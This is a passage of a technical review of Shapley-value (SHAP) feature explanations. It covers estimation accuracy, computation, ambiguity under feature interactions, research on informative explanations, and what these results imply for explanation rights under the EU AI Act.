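### How well recovery works in practice

The theorem is about exact scores, but software estimates them. Bordt and von Luxburg tested recovery with estimated scores on an order-1 GAM that uses Californian census data to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. They ran Kernel SHAP with default settings and plotted the scores for one feature, a code for the area where the person works. The GAM's curve for this feature is a step function, and the scores lie almost exactly on it.

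An order-1 GAM is an easy case for Kernel SHAP, however. As *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) describes, the algorithm evaluates v for a sample of feature sets and fits a linear function with one coefficient per feature. In an order-1 GAM, knowing a feature adds the same amount to v whatever else is known, so a linear function fits perfectly. The remaining error comes from estimating the averages inside v. The close match is therefore little evidence that Kernel SHAP is accurate for models with interactions.

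Whether Shapley explanations recover the GAM also depends on which output one explains. The test used the GAM's log-odds, and converting these to a probability introduces interactions. Suppose the log-odds are 1 + 2x₁ + x₂, with the features of the running example. On the log-odds scale, x₁ = 1 always gets a score of 2. On the probability scale, it gets 0.28 when x₂ = 1 and 0.35 when x₂ = −1. The scores for an order-1 GAM's probabilities therefore may not lie on its curves.

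Higher-order interactions are harder to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg studied this with checkerboard functions, which return 0 or 1 depending on the colour of the square that contains the point. On a board with k dimensions, the colour is unpredictable until all k coordinates are known, so the function has a single k-way interaction and no lower-order effects. They used between 100 and 1,000,000 samples to estimate each value of v. With few samples, the estimates contained spurious lower-order effects. For k = 3, these disappeared as the number of samples increased, and the estimate of the interaction became precise. For k = 7, the estimates reliably showed that a high-order interaction was present, but its estimated size remained imprecise at any reasonable number of samples.

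Higher-order components are harder to estimate largely because their alternating sums include more values of v. A 3-way component combines 8 values, and a 7-way component combines 128. If the errors in these values are independent and equally large, the 7-way component needs 16 times as many samples for the same precision.

They found a similar pattern in a nearest-neighbour classifier for the commuting data. For one person, they estimated the full decomposition with 500, 5,000 and all 133,549 observations per value of v. Here are three of its components:

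| Component | 500 | 5,000 | 133,549 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest main effect | 0.236 | 0.248 | 0.251 |
| A three-way interaction | −0.027 | −0.014 | −0.008 |
| A four-way interaction | 0.0043 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |

The main effect barely changes, but the small sample exaggerates the three-way interaction more than threefold and the four-way interaction more than eightfold. The paper's bar plots are more stable than the individual components because each bar sums many of them, but the plot based on 500 samples still shows fourth- and fifth-order effects that partly disappear with 5,000.

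### Computing the scores

An exact explanation requires computing v for all 2^d sets of features, and each value is an average over many runs of the model. The paper's Python package, nshap, evaluates every set even if the user requests only a low-order explanation. With ten features and the default of 1,000 samples, explaining one case takes about a million model runs. The documentation gives about ten features as the practical limit and recommends the package for research only. It also suggests checking the precision by increasing the number of samples and seeing whether the result changes. In one of the introductory examples, the code for Faith-Shap mistakenly calls the Shapley Taylor function, which can return different scores.

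Most of this work is unnecessary if we already know that the model is a low-order GAM. The component for a group of features depends only on the values of v for subsets of that group, so for an order-2 GAM with 20 features we need 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 values of v instead of more than a million.

For other models, later software uses sampling or the model's structure. The *shapiq* package (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) collects such algorithms, computes interactions of any order, and includes a dedicated method for tree models. It also provides precomputed correct values for 11 applications, so researchers can measure an approximation's error.

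PolySHAP extends Kernel SHAP by adding interactions to the linear fit. If it includes all groups of up to k features, it estimates the Faith-Shap scores of order k, from which one can calculate ordinary Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues also prove that Kernel SHAP gets the benefit of pair interactions without fitting them if it samples each set of features together with its complement. Improving on that requires interactions among three features. These helped in tests with up to 30 features, but the gains were modest with 60 or more. Sixty features form 34,220 triples, and the tests allowed at most 20,000 evaluations of v.

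An exact calculation is sometimes feasible when the features are categorical. Ferrere and colleagues solve one system of equations for the whole dataset, and can then explain any case immediately. This took 0.5 seconds for a dataset with 1,728 possible inputs and 54 seconds for one with 12,960.

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) speeds up a related but different calculation. Its value function intervenes on a causal system, so setting one variable can change others downstream. If one variable blocks every path from another to the outcome, fixing the blocking variable alone has the same effect as fixing both, so the algorithm skips the duplicate. Interventional SHAP changes only the model's inputs, each of which feeds directly into the prediction. No feature blocks another, so this shortcut does not speed up the calculation.

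## What feature scores leave out when features interact

When features interact, a feature's Shapley value is the sum of its main effect and an equal share of each interaction it is part of. The total alone is not enough to work out these parts, so many different models can have the same explanation.

### Different functions with the same scores

At (1, 1), the running example predicts 6 and gives scores of 3.5 and 2.5. The function 3.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ has the same prediction and the same scores there, although it has no interaction. In fact, every function of the form

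(3.5 − c/2)x₁ + (2.5 − c/2)x₂ + c·x₁x₂

has these scores at (1, 1), whatever the number c. Here are the outputs for c = 0, 3 and 6, where c = 3 is the running example:

| Function | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ | 6 | 1 | −1 | −6 |
| 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂ | 6 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 6x₁x₂ | 6 | −5 | −7 | 6 |

If both features change from 1 to −1, the prediction could fall to −6, fall to 0 or stay at 6, and the explanation for (1, 1) doesn't show which. Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that individual Shapley values cannot show whether a model consists of main effects or complex interactions. Different functions can also have the same n-Shapley Values for any order n below the number of features.

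Scores at several points can distinguish the two functions. At (1, −1), for example, the score of x₁ is 3.5 for the first function and 0.5 for the second. A developer can compute as many scores as needed, but a loan applicant who receives a single explanation cannot make this comparison.

### A score of zero

Let f = x₁ − 2x₁x₂, with the same independent features as before. At (1, 1) the output is −1. The main effect of x₁ is 1 and its half of the interaction is −1, so its score is 0, while x₂ gets −1. Changing x₁ to −1 would still move the output from −1 to +1, so a feature with a score of 0 can affect the output. Bordt and von Luxburg note that a feature can also score zero because it belongs to several interactions with different signs.

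A feature can score 0 even when the model has no interactions. *InstaSHAP* gives the example cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), where both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1/4 the first feature scores 0 because the cosine equals its average there. To check whether a feature matters at all, *InstaSHAP* suggests measuring how much its score varies over the data. In f = x₁ − 2x₁x₂, the score of x₁ is 0 at two of the four inputs and 2 and −2 at the others, so its variance is 2. When features are independent, the variance is zero only if the feature has no effect on the model.

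### Scores are not slopes

For the cosine, the score measures how far the curve lies above or below its average at a point, not how steep it is there. Shapley values are often mistaken for an approximation of the model near the point, like the one a gradient gives. But at x₁ = 1/4, where the cosine is steepest, with a slope of −2π, the score is 0. At x₁ = 0, where the slope is 0, the score reaches its maximum of 1.

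Bordt and von Luxburg stress that the scores depend on the coordinates of the point but not on its local neighbourhood. Suppose we changed a model only in a tiny region around one applicant, without changing the applicant's own prediction. The gradient could change completely, but the scores would barely change, because they compare the prediction with averages over the whole dataset. A positive Shapley value for income therefore doesn't imply that a slightly higher income would raise the prediction. Other methods do work locally, such as LIME, which fits a linear function to the model's outputs near the point.

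### How much interaction classifiers contain

All this matters little in practice if trained models contain hardly any interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg measure the amount with the interventional Shapley-GAM, by computing

E[ Σ |S| · |f_S(x_S)| ] / E[ Σ |f_S(x_S)| ],

where |S| is the number of features in the group S. This is the average number of features per component, with larger components counting for more. A GAM without interactions scores 1. In the running example, the components have absolute sizes 2, 1 and 3 at every point, so the average degree of interaction is (1·2 + 1·1 + 2·3) / 6 = 1.5.

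Bordt and von Luxburg compared a GAM without interactions, gradient-boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN). They used four datasets: the Californian income data, the Californian commuting data, 1,000 German credit records, and the Iris measurements of 150 flowers. The classifiers differed greatly in how much interaction they contained. The GAM was fairly competitive on all four datasets, although at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate on the more complex ones.

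The kNN classifier had a very high degree of interaction and still tended to be less accurate than the GAM. This is plausible, because whether a stored case counts as a near neighbour depends on all the features at once, even if the outcome depends on them separately. A kNN prediction is still easy to explain by showing the stored cases that determined it (a single flower on the Iris data). So a model may be simple to explain even when a high degree of interaction makes its feature scores hard to interpret.

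The comparison is small, and estimation errors can make a model look more interactive than it is. Ten features allow 1,013 different interactions, and the measure adds up their absolute values, so the errors do not cancel. Bordt and von Luxburg chose datasets with few features partly to limit this problem.

### Comparing a model with a GAM

Nobody can compute a full decomposition for a model with hundreds of features. *InstaSHAP* proposes a cheaper check, based on a theorem about observational SHAP. Suppose we know that the model belongs to some class of functions and want to use its scores to test hypotheses about it. According to the theorem, the scores can settle every such hypothesis only if no function in the class has interactions. (The proof assumes that the class also contains the functions without interactions. Otherwise a class with one member would be an exception, because there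 would be nothing left to test.)

The theorem concerns a set of explanations, obtained by starting from a chosen point, changing each feature in turn, and recording that feature's score. If the model has no interactions, adding up the resulting curves recovers it up to a constant. In the running example, starting from (1, 1), the curves are 3.5x₁ and 2.5x₂, so their sum is the additive function from the first table. One could still notice the interaction by changing x₁ and tracking the score of x₂, which drops from 2.5 to −0.5 when x₁ changes sign.

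The proposed check is to train a GAM on the same data. If it matches the black box's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, one can generally trust the SHAP explanations, and otherwise one should be wary of them. The paper reports these results, where the last column shows the best GAM with interactions:

| Task | Neural network | GAM of order 1 | GAM with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species, accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |
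| 37 bird families, accuracy | 81.8% | 53.7% | 66.8% |
| Seven types of tree cover, accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Hourly bicycle rentals, error | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |

In the bicycle data, the hour interacts strongly with whether it is a working day, because people ride at different times at the weekend. In the tree data, altitude and soil type are correlated and partly carry the same information. Observational SHAP treats this overlap as an interaction too, and readers can't tell from its scores whether features interact or are only correlated.

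For the bird photographs, the features are patches of the image. The order-1 GAM adds up contributions from single patches, and the best GAM with interactions uses three-by-three blocks of patches. Its accuracy at identifying species is still 18 percentage points below the network's. The paper presents this gap as strong evidence that SHAP oversimplifies the network, but notes that a better GAM design might narrow it.

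An accuracy gap is only indirect evidence of interactions in the black box, because it compares how well two trained models perform a task. A GAM may do badly because it was poorly trained. It may also do well even when the black box has many interactions, as with kNN, so a check based on accuracy alone would miss them. Comparing predictions is better, since a GAM that reproduces the black box everywhere is the same function. But even an exact match is no guarantee for observational SHAP when features are correlated, as the earlier example of x₁ + x₂ showed.

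### When an explanation is informative

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more generally what a single explanation adds to our knowledge of a model. Bordt and von Luxburg jointly supervised this work.

Suppose again that we know the model belongs to a certain class of functions. The prediction for one case rules out the functions that predict something else, and the explanation rules out more. For example, if the class consists of the functions ax₁ + bx₂ + cx₁x₂, a prediction of 6 at (1, 1) leaves two of the three coefficients free, and the scores 3.5 and 2.5 leave only one free.

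Günther and colleagues call an explanation *informative* if the functions that remain after the explanation form a less complex set than those that remained after the prediction. Ruling out a few functions is not enough. They measure the complexity of a set F by its Rademacher complexity,

R_n(F) = E[ max (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(zᵢ) ],

where the maximum runs over all functions f in F, z₁ to z_n are random cases, and each σᵢ is a random label of −1 or +1. The value is high if F contains a function that fits almost any set of labels. If the explanation doesn't lower it, the remaining functions can fit arbitrary outcomes on new cases as well as before.

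By this definition, interventional SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth when the features are continuous. The scores for a case depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one exact feature value with that case. New cases almost never do. A deep tree can therefore put each new case in a tiny region of its own, return any label there, and keep the scores unchanged by adjusting its outputs elsewhere. (The paper states this for every tree with outputs between −1 and 1. A tree that always returns 1 is an exception, because only one function, apart from differences of probability zero, has an average of 1.)

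For trees of limited depth, SHAP is informative if n is large enough. Subtracting the sum of the scores from the prediction gives the average output. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K regions, and if fitting the new cases takes all of them, it may be impossible to keep the required average.

SHAP is also uninformative for GAMs whose curves are trees of unlimited depth, even though it recovers GAMs exactly. Both results hold because recovery uses the scores at all ages, which together trace out the whole curve, while the negative result is about what we can infer from a single score. Suppose the curve for age lies 0.2 above its average at exactly 60. SHAP correctly returns 0.2, but if the curve may jump anywhere, this score doesn't restrict the curve's value at 60.1. Günther and colleagues add that collecting more uninformative explanations does not help, however many there are.

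Real GAMs are usually less erratic. If we know that a curve is a step function and where its steps are, one score gives its height across a whole step, relative to the curve's unknown average. Günther and colleagues prove a positive result of this kind for functions that are constant on the cells of a known grid. They also show how it can fail when two features are always equal. Most cells then contain no data, so one can choose the model's outputs there to produce the required scores without changing any prediction on real data.

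Günther and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a local explanation should give reasons for one decision and need not help us reconstruct the model. They reply that the algorithms compute their explanations from the model's behaviour elsewhere, and that it is hard to judge an algorithm formally if each explanation is considered alone. This is a reasonable defence of the framework, but the definition does ignore some real information. Even for a deep tree, the scores reveal the exact average output, which the recipient may not have known. The definition also counts any reduction in complexity, however small, so the positive results don't guarantee that an explanation is useful. The paper leaves measuring the amount of information to future work.

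### What the authors conclude for law

Bordt and von Luxburg make no argument about regulation in the 2023 paper, but they took a position in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022). There they accept post-hoc explanations in cooperative situations, such as debugging a model, where everyone wants a useful explanation. They reject them in adversarial situations, such as when a bank must explain a refused loan to a customer who may want to contest the decision.

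Their reason is that the bank has too much choice, because it selects the explanation method, its settings, the model and the comparison data, and none of these has a uniquely correct option. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when both made the same prediction for a patient. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of one trained on random labels. In a constructed example with two population groups, changing the comparison data from everyone to one group moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

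Disclosure would reduce this freedom somewhat. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind feature scores. But a bank could still make the choices that suit it and then disclose them. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanations and test the model directly, for example for discrimination. Writing while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, they argued that developers would have to use interpretable models for high-risk uses if the final law required strong explainability for them.

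The objection in the 2025 paper goes further because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Günther and colleagues cite Article 86 of the AI Act as an example of a legal right to an explanation, and "find it hard to imagine" that current local post-hoc methods would be appropriate under the Act. They would require additional information from the developer, such as an assurance that the model is simple or a guarantee that explanations change little within a stated distance of the case. They prove that such a guarantee can make gradient explanations informative, but give no corresponding result for SHAP.

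The legal question also depends on what Article 86 requires an explanation to achieve, and Günther and colleagues acknowledge that the interpretation of such laws is still debated. An applicant needs more information to predict the model's other decisions than to learn which factors the bank considered. The results of Günther and colleagues are most relevant to predicting decisions, but the zero-score example shows that feature scores can also mislead applicants about which factors the bank considered.

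### Reporting interactions as well

Defenders of Shapley-based explanations can respond by reporting the interactions too, which works for both small examples. At order 2, the three functions in the first table no longer look alike at (1, 1), because their interaction scores are 0, 3 and 6. For x₁ − 2x₁x₂, the score of 0 for x₁ becomes a main effect of 1 and an interaction of −2. Bordt and von Luxburg recommend n-Shapley Values to practitioners for debugging black-box models.

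On the bicycle and tree tasks in *InstaSHAP*, GAMs with interactions among only a few features did slightly better than the neural networks, so such interactions may often be enough for data in tables. *InstaSHAP* instead concludes from the bicycle data that training an interpretable model is better than explaining a black box if both are equally accurate. The bird results are less encouraging, because including interactions within blocks of nine patches still left a large gap.

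Reporting interactions up to order k also relaxes the limit but doesn't remove it. *InstaSHAP* extends its theorem to Faith-Shap, showing that scores of order k are enough to settle every hypothesis only if no function in the class has an interaction among more than k features. Raising k increases the number of scores and makes them harder to estimate.

Interaction scores also don't meet the objection about deep trees. They are computed from the same values of v as ordinary Shapley values, so they depend on the same model outputs. The labels a deep tree gives to new cases can therefore be arbitrary while every interaction score for one case stays the same. To draw conclusions about other cases from a single explanation, the recipient also needs to know something about the model as a whole, such as a limit on its depth.
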